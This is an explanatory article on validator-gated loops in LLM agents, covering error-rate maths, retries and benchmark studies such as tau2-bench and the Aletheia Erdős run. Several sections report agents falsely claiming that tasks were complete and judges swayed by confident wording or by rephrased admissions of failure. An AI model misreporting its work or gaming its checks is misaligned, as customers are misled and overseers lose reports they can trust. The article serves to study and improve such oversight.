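# Validator-gated reasoning loops in LLM agents

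## What does a validator add to a reasoning-and-acting loop?

In a validator-gated reasoning loop, an AI agent's work counts as finished only after a checking step, called a validator, approves it. The agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), which by itself only takes in and produces text. The program gives the model a goal, carries out the operations specified in the model's output, feeds the results back as text, and repeats this until the output indicates that the task is done. The validator inspects what the agent has produced and approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

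The operations are called tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes, typically a function name and its arguments. The harness, which is ordinary code around the model, reads the request, runs the function (such as a database query or a refund), and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.

### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop its standard form. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting", and one turn of the loop has three parts:

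1. The model writes a thought, a sentence or two of free text about what it knows and what it needs next.
2. The model writes an action, which is a tool call, and the harness executes it.
3. The harness appends the tool's result, the observation, and the next turn begins.

At step *t*, the model chooses its next action from the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the record of all observations *o* and actions *a* so far. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions to include any piece of language. A thought is then an action that does not affect the outside world and returns no observation. It only changes the context from which the model chooses its later steps.

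Retrieval, the fetching of documents to answer a question, needs no separate mechanism in this loop. For question answering, the ReAct agent had three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, *lookup* returned the next sentence on that page containing a given string, and *finish* submitted an answer and ended the task. The model therefore chooses to look something up or to stop in the same way that it would choose to change a database record.

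ReAct's original results were mixed. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best prompt that used actions without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% of a model that reasoned step by step without tools. In a hand-labelled sample of failed HotpotQA runs, faulty reasoning caused 47% of the failures, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and searches that returned nothing useful caused 23%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for the gains, attributing them to the similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the task rather than to the interleaving of thought and action. The loop still became common, and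 *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) found some variant of it in about 60% of the 70 open-source agent projects it surveyed.

### Who decides that the task is done?

In a plain reasoning-and-acting loop, the model itself decides when to stop. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) lists four jobs that ReAct gives to a single model: choosing the strategy, choosing each action, formatting it, and judging whether the result is good enough. It also points out that nothing outside the loop can reject the output. Harnesses usually cap the number of steps (Yao and colleagues allowed seven on HotpotQA), which keeps a stuck agent from running forever but doesn't check whether its answer is right.

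According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a step in the agent frameworks that dominate current deployments still ends when the agent's own output signals completion. The paper cites an agent harness that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator to later work.

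Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how far such declarations can be trusted. The study used nearly 10,000 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, by models of the Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 generation. Among the runs that failed, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks ended with the agent telling the customer that an action was complete when it was not. These false reports occurred in roughly one in ten of all airline and retail runs. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, the ReAct agents set a "success" flag every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so the flag was worthless as evidence that the task had succeeded.

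### The gated loop

A validator takes the last of the four jobs away from the model. The agent can still say that it has finished, but the harness treats this as a request for a check. Bhardwaj and colleagues reduce the design to a worker that attempts the task, a gate that decides, and a budget that limits the attempts. In pseudocode:

```
feedback = none
repeat (1 + retry_limit) times:
    work = agent(task, feedback)         # a complete ReAct loop
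    verdict, reason = validator(task, work)
    if verdict is APPROVE:
        return work
    feedback = reason
return NOT_APPROVED
```

The retry limit is the maximum number of attempts the harness allows after the first is rejected, so a limit of 3 means at most four attempts and four checks. The first approval ends the loop, so no later step can catch a wrong approval, whereas a wrong rejection leads to another attempt.

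Anthropic sells a version of this loop, described in *Define outcomes*. The developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished product, and the harness sets up a separate grader to apply it. The grader returns a verdict and explains which criteria passed and which failed. The agent receives this explanation and starts another round. The default is three iterations and the maximum is 20.

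The pseudocode leaves much unspecified, including the type of validator. It can be a program check, such as a test suite, schema check or database query, or a model judge, which is another call to a language model. A program check takes little compute and usually gives the same verdict on the same input, but it covers only what someone has managed to express as code. For example, Anthropic's sample rubric for a financial model requires that growth assumptions be "explicitly stated and reasonable". No simple program can test whether an assumption is reasonable, but a model judge can at least try.

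Designers must also decide what evidence the validator sees. It can read only the final answer, read the full transcript with the agent's reasoning, or instead check the database that the agent was supposed to change. Anthropic gives its grader a separate context window so that the agent's choices along the way do not influence the grade. Bhardwaj and colleagues are stricter, in that their validator never receives the transcript and the agent has no permission to edit the files containing the validator's code.

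The check can run at different points. A final check runs once, when the agent says it has finished. A pre-action check runs on a proposed tool call before the harness executes it, which makes most sense for irreversible calls, such as a bank transfer. The pseudocode shows a final check, but it also describes a pre-action check if `work` is a single proposed call.

What the agent learns from a rejection depends on the type of feedback. In a survey of agent reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish reflective feedback, where a written critique goes into the context and the model revises its answer, from validator-driven feedback, where the agent gets only a pass or fail and starts again without being told what went wrong. Many practical systems, including Anthropic's, combine an outside verdict with a written reason.

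Finally, the retries may run out. The harness can then deliver the last draft anyway, report failure, or hand the case to a person. Bhardwaj and colleagues record exhausted retries as HALT and use ERROR when the validator could not produce a verdict, for instance because its reference data were missing. The distinction indicates whether to fix the work or the validation setup.

### A constructed example

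In a hypothetical example, a customer of an online shop asks to return a kettle from order 4471 for a refund. The agent can look up orders, search the shop's policies, create a return and reply to the customer. The validator is a program that runs when the agent has a reply ready. It checks the shop's returns table for order 4471 and approves the reply if it finds an entry.

1. The agent looks up the order. It contains a kettle and a toaster, delivered 12 days ago.
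2. The agent searches the policies and finds that customers have 30 days to return a product.
3. The agent concludes that the return is allowed and drafts a reply: the return is registered and the refund is on its way. It has not created a return.
4. The validator queries the table, finds nothing, and rejects the draft with the reason "no return exists for order 4471".
5. On its second attempt the agent reads the reason, creates the return for the kettle, receives a return number and puts it in the reply.
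6. The validator finds the entry and approves. The reply goes out.

The wrong draft in step 3 is the kind of failure Advani describes, a confident message with no matching record in the database. The validator caught it because it checked the database instead of the draft's wording.

Suppose instead that the customer had already returned the toaster from the same order last week. The agent makes the same mistake and writes the same draft. The task required a return for the kettle, but the same validator checks only whether the order has any return. It queries the table for order 4471, finds the toaster's entry and approves the draft. The customer reads that her refund is coming, and no one at the shop has any reason to look at the case again.

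The same validator can also reject correct work. If it reads a copy of the database that lags a minute behind the original, it may not find a return that the agent has just created. The agent, told that no return exists, may well create a second one.

### Verdicts against the truth

Measuring such errors requires a reference, called the ground truth, that neither the agent nor the validator can see. In tau2-bench, the ground truth is the state the database should be in at the end of the task, and a program compares it with the state the agent left. Comparing the validator's verdicts with the ground truth gives a table with four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 100 attempts, each checked once.

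| | Work is correct | Work is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator approves | 54 | 10 (false acceptances) | 64 |
| Validator rejects | 6 (false rejections) | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Four rates come out of it:

- The base success rate is the share of attempts that are correct before any checking, here 60%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that the validator approves, 10 out of 40, or 25%.
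- The false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects, 6 out of 60, or 10%.
- The precision of approval is the share of approved work that is correct, 54 out of 64, or 84%.

The rate at which a validator rejects correct work and the rate at which it accepts wrong work are informative only together, because a validator can bring the first to zero by approving everything and the second to zero by rejecting everything.

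Precision of approval matters most to the person who receives the result, and it depends on the base success rate as well as the validator's error rates. With base success rate *p*, false acceptance rate *f* and false rejection rate *r*, it equals *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls the same ratio "precision of acceptance". A validator that works well on easy tasks can therefore mislead on harder ones, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the validator above moves to tasks where only 20 attempts in 100 are correct. With unchanged error rates, it approves 18 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and precision falls from 84% to 47%.

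### Reflexion and Self-Refine

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was one of two papers from March 2023 that made critique and retry a standard technique. It used an actor (for some tasks a ReAct agent), an evaluator that scored each attempt, and a model that turned the score and transcript into written advice. The advice went into a short memory for the next trial, and the trials continued until an attempt passed the evaluator. This method solved 130 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld. The evaluator for those tasks was a hand-written rule that triggered when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions.

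For programming, the model wrote its own tests and used them as the validator. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, accuracy rose from GPT-4's 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the tests, since 16.3% of the MBPP programs that passed them were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. They also tried removing parts of the system on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The full system solved 68%, a single attempt solved 60%, and written reflection without tests solved 52%, so revising without tests was worse than not revising.

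In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, commented on it and revised it for up to four rounds, without a separate evaluator. The average gain was about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, such as rewriting dialogue and speeding up code. Mathematics scores barely rose, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the checking, since ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points.

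### The trouble with "false positive"

Authors in this literature define "positive" differently, so anyone comparing error rates has to check each definition. Iyengar counts an approval as a positive, so the "false positive rate" is the false acceptance rate. Advani trains detectors to find failures, so a false positive there would be good work that the detector flags as bad. In *E-valuator* (2025), the "false alarm rate" is also a false rejection rate, the probability of flagging a successful run as unsuccessful. Yao and colleagues use "false positive" for a right answer that the model reached through invented facts or reasoning.

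Reported error rates also use different denominators. The 16.3% that Shinn and colleagues report as a false positive rate is the share of approved programs that were wrong, or one minus the precision of approval, not the share of wrong programs that were approved. Similarly, their table of test results shows that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests were correct, not that the tests rejected 59% of correct programs.

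Even the plainer term "false accept" can give different rates, depending on the denominator. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports 25 false accepts among the 69 candidate answers from a small model named Ornith that passed the public checks, or 36%. Another 39 candidates failed those checks, and all of them also failed the final tests that served as ground truth, so Ornith produced 64 wrong candidates in all. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that passed the public checks, is 25 out of 64, or 39%. The precision of approval, which is the share of passing candidates that were correct, is 44 out of 69, or 64%.

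## How good can the results be, given the validator's error rates?

Precision of approval describes a single check, but a gated loop may run several. The loop can end with a correct result, a wrong result that the validator approved, or no approved result. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, three rates are enough to calculate how often each outcome occurs.

### The success formula

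Let *p* be the base success rate, *t* the rate at which the validator approves correct work (one minus the false rejection rate), and *f* the false acceptance rate. Two quantities describe a single attempt:

- *a* = *tp* is the chance that the work is correct and the validator approves it.
- *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the chance that the validator approves the work, right or wrong.

The loop reaches attempt number *k* only if the validator has rejected the *k* − 1 attempts before it, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1). The chance of delivering a correct result at exactly that attempt is therefore *a*(1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1). Adding these terms for all attempts from 1 to *N* gives a geometric series, and the same steps work for wrong results:

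```
P(correct result)     = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
P(wrong result)       = (1 − a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
P(no approved result) = (1 − s)^N
```

*N* includes the first attempt, so it equals the retry limit plus one. Iyengar proves the first line for a slightly different procedure, in which the system draws all *N* candidates at once and submits a random one from those the validator approves. The result also applies to the loop because choosing at random among the approved candidates is the same as shuffling all the candidates and taking the first approved one.

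The formula has two factors. The first, *a*/*s*, is the precision of approval from the previous section. The second, 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts, *N*, grows. The share of correct results therefore approaches *a*/*s* but cannot exceed it, however many retries are allowed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same limit to define "verifier gain", the most that a validator can add through resampling, as the precision of approval minus the base success rate.

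*Odds Law* (2026) shows that a validator's approval multiplies the odds that work is correct by *t*/*f*, where *t* is the share of correct work it approves and *f* is the share of wrong work it approves. This holds however the agent produced the work, so *t*/*f* limits how much validation can improve the results. If 40 attempts in 100 are correct, the odds before validation are 40 to 60. A validator that approves 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work multiplies these odds by nine. One that approves both at the same rate leaves them unchanged, so its approval carries no information. Lowering *f* usually helps more than raising *t*. If a validator already approves 90% of correct work, raising *t* can increase the ratio by at most a ninth, while each halving of *f* doubles it.

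### Retries raise both kinds of result

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) provides suitable rates from simulated retail customer service, where a model judge checked each finished run. Of 229 runs, 92 were correct and 137 were wrong. The judge accepted 76 of the correct runs and 54 of the wrong ones. That gives *p* = 92/229 (40%), *t* = 76/92 (83%) and *f* = 54/137 (39%), so the ceiling is 76/130, or 58%.

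The study ran the judge once, after the agent had finished, and did not retry rejected runs. The table below therefore illustrates what a loop would deliver if every new attempt had these same rates and were independent of earlier ones.

| Attempts allowed | Correct result | Wrong result | No approved result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, without a validator | 40% | 60% | – |
| 1 | 33% | 24% | 43% |
| 2 | 48% | 34% | 19% |
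| 3 | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 58% | 42% | 0% |

Retries raise the shares of both correct and wrong results. Each extra attempt converts part of the last column into delivered answers, always in the ratio of 76 correct to 54 wrong. An approved answer from this loop therefore has a 58% chance of being right, whether the harness allowed one attempt or a hundred. Retries reduce the number of people who receive no answer. That may be valuable, but a team that reports only the rise in correct results from 33% to 54% omits that wrong results also rose, from 24% to 38%.

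In the retail illustration, a single checked attempt delivers fewer correct results than no validator, 33% against 40%, because the judge discards some correct runs and nothing replaces them. A second attempt more than makes up for the loss. Iyengar found a similar loss in real data from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues from public code repositories. When an agent had one attempt per issue, filtering its patches through a model judge lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

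Three attempts reach 92% of the ceiling, because each attempt multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − *s*, which is 0.43 here. Even with no limit on attempts, the loop would need only 1/*s* on average, or about 1.8. When *f* is very small, the early attempts behave almost as they would with a perfect validator. Iyengar shows that the shortfall in correct results, compared with a validator that never approves wrong work, is at most *N* × *f*(1 − *p*).

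A better validator would improve the results far more than a higher retry limit would. Raising the ceiling to 95% with the same agent and the same *t* would require reducing the false acceptance rate from 39% to about 3%.

The 39% is slightly too high for a loop that runs the check only when the agent says it has finished. The judge did not reject 54 wrong runs, and in six of those the agent never claimed completion. If the harness counted those six as failed attempts, *f* would be 35% and the ceiling 61%.

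### The same validator on harder tasks

The ceiling is the precision of approval, the share of approved work that is correct, so it also falls when the same validator is used on harder tasks. This base-rate effect becomes severe when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent solves 1% of tasks, and the validator approves 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The validator approves 90 of the correct attempts and 990 of the wrong ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 approvals, about 8%, are correct.

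Most people would consider this validator good. On tasks where the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the validator's approvals would be right 93% of the time. The next table applies the formula to three validators at five base success rates.

| Base success rate | Retail judge (*t* = 83%, *f* = 39%) | *t* = 90%, *f* = 10% | *t* = 90%, *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| 40% | 58% | 86% | 98% |
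| 20% | 34% | 69% | 96% |
| 10% | 19% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 48% |

Retries don't make approvals more reliable, and they increase the number of tasks that end with a wrong answer. With a base success rate of 1% and the middle validator, a loop of ten attempts would deliver a correct result for about 6% of tasks and a wrong one for about 62%. For approvals to be right 95% of the time at this base rate, the validator could approve only about one in 2,000 wrong answers.

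The retail data show this effect. Zhang and colleagues tested six models, each of which judged its own runs, and base success rates in those runs ranged from 8% to 63%. The weakest model, GLM-4-Flash, completed 4 of 48 runs correctly, and its judge accepted 12 of the 44 wrong ones (27%). DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 30 of 48 correctly, and its judge accepted 14 of the 18 wrong ones (78%). GLM's judge had a much lower false acceptance rate, but at most 25% of its approvals were right (4 of 16, if it approved every correct run), compared with at most 68% for DeepSeek's (30 of 44). These samples are small, but they show why a false acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to how far to trust an approval.

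They also show that *f* may change along with *p*. Each column of the table holds the validator's error rates fixed while the tasks get harder. This isolates the base-rate effect, but in practice the error rates will rarely stay exactly the same.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

A run of Google DeepMind's Aletheia shows how reliable a validator's approvals were on tasks that an agent could rarely solve. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English, checks it with a model judge and revises it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which took place from December 2 to 9, 2025, and covered 700 problems listed as open on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

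For 212 of the problems, the agent returned a solution that had passed its internal check. Human mathematicians then graded these solutions. They set 12 aside as ambiguous, for example because the question itself was open-ended, and reached a definite verdict on the other 200:

| Verdict of the human graders | Solutions | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
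| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the solutions the validator approved, 31.5% were valid proofs under Aletheia's interpretation of the problem, and 6.5% answered the question Erdős was asking.

The second figure is close to the 8% in the constructed example only by coincidence. Nobody graded the 488 problems for which no solution passed the check, so the base success rate and the rate of false rejections are unknown. The rate of false acceptance was at least 22%, because the validator approved flawed work on 137 of 625 problems if none of those 488 ended with a correct solution, and the rate is higher if any did. This rate is per problem, after all of Aletheia's revisions, so the rate for a single check may have been lower.

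*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700, about 2%, as the share of open problems that Aletheia solved, because the 13 include answers that the agent found in the literature and the 700 include problems that were open only according to the website. Nine of the 13 already had published solutions, of which Aletheia located five and rediscovered four. The other four results appeared to be new, but two of them answered only part of a problem.

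The gap between 31.5% and 6.5% comes from 50 solutions that were technically correct but relied on an unintended reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Feng and colleagues trace most of these cases to ambiguous notation and definitions. The website explains its conventions, but the agent had not received them. A validator working from the same incomplete statement has little chance of noticing the misreading. More careful checking of the proofs could have removed the 137 flawed solutions, but it would still have left about four vacuous answers for every meaningful one.

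Even the human graders did not always agree. Five mathematicians graded the original solution to problem 1051, the most interesting of the new results. Four accepted a step that the agent had justified as "standard", but the fifth considered it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

The validator was still useful as a filter, because the team could not have examined 700 solutions by hand and it removed more than two thirds of them. But its approvals were not reliable, since the experts had to grade about 15 solutions for each one that counted.

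These figures describe a system from December 2025, and later systems solve far more. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists three famous Erdős problems that AI has solved, including the unit distance conjecture. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 from about 4,000 attempted problems. It also reports that in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Better models raise the base success rate on any fixed set of problems, but people then turn to harder problems, where the rate is low again.

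### When the validator never approves wrong work

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, selected them from the most difficult and interesting ones. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models up to $300 and 72 hours for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved none. At a success rate this low, if a model judge had the error rates in the earlier example, most of the proofs it approved would be wrong.

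The benchmark instead uses a program to check proofs. The agent must write its proof in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. A separate program then confirms that the submission proves exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's standard axioms, and it runs the whole proof through Lean's core checker again. Unless that software has a bug, the false acceptance rate is zero, so additional attempts can only add correct results. The formula then reduces to 1 − (1 − *tp*)^*N* and the ceiling rises to 100%, however hard the problems are.

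Requiring proofs in Lean raises the false rejection rate. A model may find a valid argument but fail to express it in Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on published theorems that are not yet in Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their scores may therefore substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability.

With *f* at zero, such rejections only slow the loop down. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) states as a general point that rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision", but this is strictly true only when *f* is zero. When a validator also approves some wrong answers, each false rejection gives the agent another chance to produce a wrong answer that is approved. If the retail judge approved half as many correct runs and the same number of wrong ones, the ceiling would fall from 58% to 41%, barely above the 40%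 the agent achieves unaided.

A formal check also doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the intended question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent searched for Lean proofs of 353 formalized Erdős statements and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. In other cases the formal statement was a variant of the question, covered only part of it, or depended on how one read the word "density". The false acceptance rate was therefore zero for the formal statements but above zero for the original questions. To reduce this risk in the new benchmark, Bloom reviewed every statement that the team had used software to translate into Lean.

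### When tasks differ in difficulty

The success formula is exact for a single task whose attempts are independent. The calculations above apply it to an average success rate, which treats every task as equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the resulting error can be large.

In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answers problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries would be 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%. The measured figure is only 61% because the problems vary in difficulty. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample, so ten tries at those barely help. On the easier problems, the first few tries are usually enough, so later ones add little. The 61% was measured without a validator, and it is the most that a perfect one could achieve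 in ten attempts.

An imperfect validator adds a second problem, because it may approve a failed attempt at a task the agent cannot solve. In the retail example, suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on 40 out of 100 tasks and 7% of the time on the other 60. The average success rate is still 40%, and the judge's error rates are unchanged.

| Attempts allowed | Equal difficulty: correct | Equal difficulty: wrong | Mixed difficulty: correct | Mixed difficulty: wrong |
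|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 2 | 48% | 34% | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 54% | 38% | 44% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 58% | 42% | 46% | 54% |

The two cases give identical results with one attempt, so only a test with retries can distinguish them. With more attempts, their results diverge quickly. Most easy tasks leave the loop after the first check with correct answers, while the hard ones stay, so hard tasks make up 60% of the total but 80% of those that reach a second attempt. As a result, precision, the share of approved answers that are correct, falls from 58% at the first attempt to 39% at the second and 26% at the third. Under equal difficulty, it was the same at every attempt. An answer approved on the third attempt therefore deserves less trust here than one approved on the first.

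As long as the validator approves correct work more often than wrong work, calculating the ceiling from the average task always overestimates the average ceiling across easy and hard tasks, because the ceiling rises with the base success rate along a curve that flattens out. In the extreme case, the agent can never solve the task, so every approval is wrong. With a false acceptance rate of 39%, the loop would then deliver a wrong result within three attempts 78% of the time. Without a retry limit, it would do so every time.

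Giving the retries to a different model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80, and each model succeeds less than 5% of the time on the same 38 of the 128 problems. Iyengar calculates that mixing the two would add 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Agents also share failures, and 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified were not resolved by any of 175 submitted systems.

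### Error rates and attempts that are not fixed or independent

The validator's error rates can also vary from task to task. On SWE-Bench Verified, the model judge was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. When Iyengar used separate rates for each issue instead of one pooled pair, the average error in predicting the loop's success fell from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the validator was the handful of public tests that come with each problem. On most problems, no wrong program passed these tests, but on a few problems many did. An average false acceptance rate describes neither group, since the ceiling is 100% for the first and may be very low for the second.

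This variation also affects how quickly extra attempts stop helping. If the false acceptance rate is above some minimum on every task, the success rate approaches its ceiling exponentially, as in the retail table. If it is close to zero on many tasks, the success rate can keep rising over hundreds or thousands of attempts, because the validator rarely accepts a wrong answer before the agent produces a correct one.

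*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* treats the false acceptance rate as a property of each case rather than of the validator. In the worst cases, the agent tends to make the same mistake that the validator tends to miss, and the rate is close to one. Users see only answers that passed the check, so these mistakes are over-represented among the wrong answers they see.

The assumption that a gated agent loop most plainly violates is that attempts are independent. The formula assumes the agent starts afresh each time, but in a typical loop the agent reads why its work was rejected. If that helps it fix the error, later attempts have a higher success rate than *p* and the loop can exceed the calculated ceiling. If the agent submits nearly the same work again, the retry does little more than give the validator another chance to approve it. Iyengar's model leaves out duplicate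 and near-duplicate answers, which may bias it, especially when the number of attempts is large. In customer service, a rejected run may also have already cancelled an order or issued a refund, so the next attempt starts from a different database.

The formula predicts well when its inputs reflect these differences between tasks. Iyengar estimated the spread of difficulty and the validator's error rates from a small labelled sample of CodeContests attempts, then predicted the share of problems solved with up to 8,192 attempts. The predictions were off by 2.1 percentage points on average. Using each problem's raw success rate from the sample instead gave an error of 5.5 points, and extending a fitted curve gave 2.8. These attempts were separate samples from a model, not retries by an agent that had read the validator's feedback.

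## How often do validators catch agents' errors?

Few studies report both a validator's false acceptance rate and its false rejection rate. In studies from 2026, validators rejected between 61% and 97% of wrong work on average, and between 1% and 79% of correct work. Much of this variation is related to the kind of mistake in the work and the evidence available to the validator.

### Failures that the agent does not admit

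An agent that admits failure hardly needs a validator, because the harness can act on the admission. Advani therefore used text patterns to sort the 1,730 failed tau2-bench runs by what the agent wrote at the end. In 753 (44%), the agent admitted it could not finish, asked for confirmation or handed the customer to a person. In 616 (36%), it claimed to have completed an action that had not happened, which Advani calls false success. The other 361 fitted neither group. The sorting agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

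Agents differ in how much they leave for a validator to catch. False successes made up 13% of the failures of GPT-5.2 but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks on whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by environment. It was nearly half in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the records, but 3% (15 of 442) in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act and check the result. Advani suggests that the customer's checking may suppress false claims, but one domain is too little evidence to establish this.

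On AppWorld, agents claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs (1,425 of 1,879). Agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret a message to label the claim. Advani excluded ReAct agents and one other design because their success flags are uninformative, along with 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing. The figure therefore describes agents that sometimes admit failure, and it comes from old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. False claims were most common in Spotify music tasks (94.5% of failures), which mostly involve reading data, and least common in Amazon tasks (65.2%), which require concrete steps such as placing an order.

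### How well judges and detectors found them

Advani gave 295 of the tau2-bench runs to five model judges, each with five different prompts, and scored the judges by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message left in, the same judge scored 0.576. Supplying the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent had not seen, gave 0.632. GPT-4o scored between 0.458 and 0.545 across all prompts. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

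On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete when the agent ended by claiming success than when it ended by admitting failure. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the list of calls to the apps, their scores rose with the length and complexity of the list, whether or not any call had changed data.

The best AppWorld score was 0.537, but this is weaker evidence of missed errors than it seems. Judges assessed whether the agent had completed its task, and the test measured how well their answers separated runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. The agent had failed in both groups, so a judge that correctly marked all 200 runs as failed, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

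Advani also trained simple classifiers, with no language model, on labelled runs. The classifiers use counts of words and word pairs or, in AppWorld, counts of the calls an agent made. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld.

Advani calculates that a person reviewing the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs would find 72% of the false successes if the classifier ranked the runs, and 13% if the best judge did. These figures exaggerate the difference. The reported precision (50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge) implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect ranking can fit only 22% of the false successes into the top tenth. AUROC does not depend on this mix, so the fairer comparison is 0.83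 for the classifier against 0.64 for the judge.

The classifiers still recognize typical wording rather than the state of the database. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.70 or below, though 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style flipped the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20–25% of cases. Of the tenth of runs that the classifier rated most suspect, half were good. That precision is tolerable for choosing which runs a person should read, but poor for a gate that acts on its own.

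### A final check in retail and airline service

AUROC measures ranking, but a gate has to approve or reject. Zhang and colleagues, whose retail data supplied the example rates in the previous section, recorded approve-or-reject verdicts. Their final check was about as minimal as a model judge can be. The agent's own model served as the judge. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. If its answer contained the word "INCOMPLETE", the harness rejected the run.

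The earlier rates imply that this judge rejected 83 of the 137 wrong retail runs (61%) and 16 of the 92 correct ones (17%). Before the check, 131 of the 229 runs (57.2%) were wrong but had ended as if complete. After the check, 48 of these (21.0% of all runs) were still accepted. Almost all of the improvement came from the rejections, since a separate set of runs without a validator had a rate similar to the one before the check (58.3%).

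This judge did better than Advani's with less information, but its test was probably easier. Its yes-or-no verdicts correspond to an AUROC of 0.72. Advani's comparison contained only failures that looked like successes. Zhang and colleagues treated a run as complete when the agent or customer ended the conversation normally, whatever the agent had said. Their 137 wrong runs therefore probably include some in which the agent admitted failure, and those are easy to reject.

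The pooled rate also hides large differences between models. The following counts come from the study's rates for each model.

| Model (agent and judge) | Correct runs | Wrong runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 48 | 2 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 42 | 6 of 16 |
| GLM-4-Air | 24 of 48 | 15 of 24 |
| Claude Haiku | 4 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 4 of 33 | 25 of 29 |
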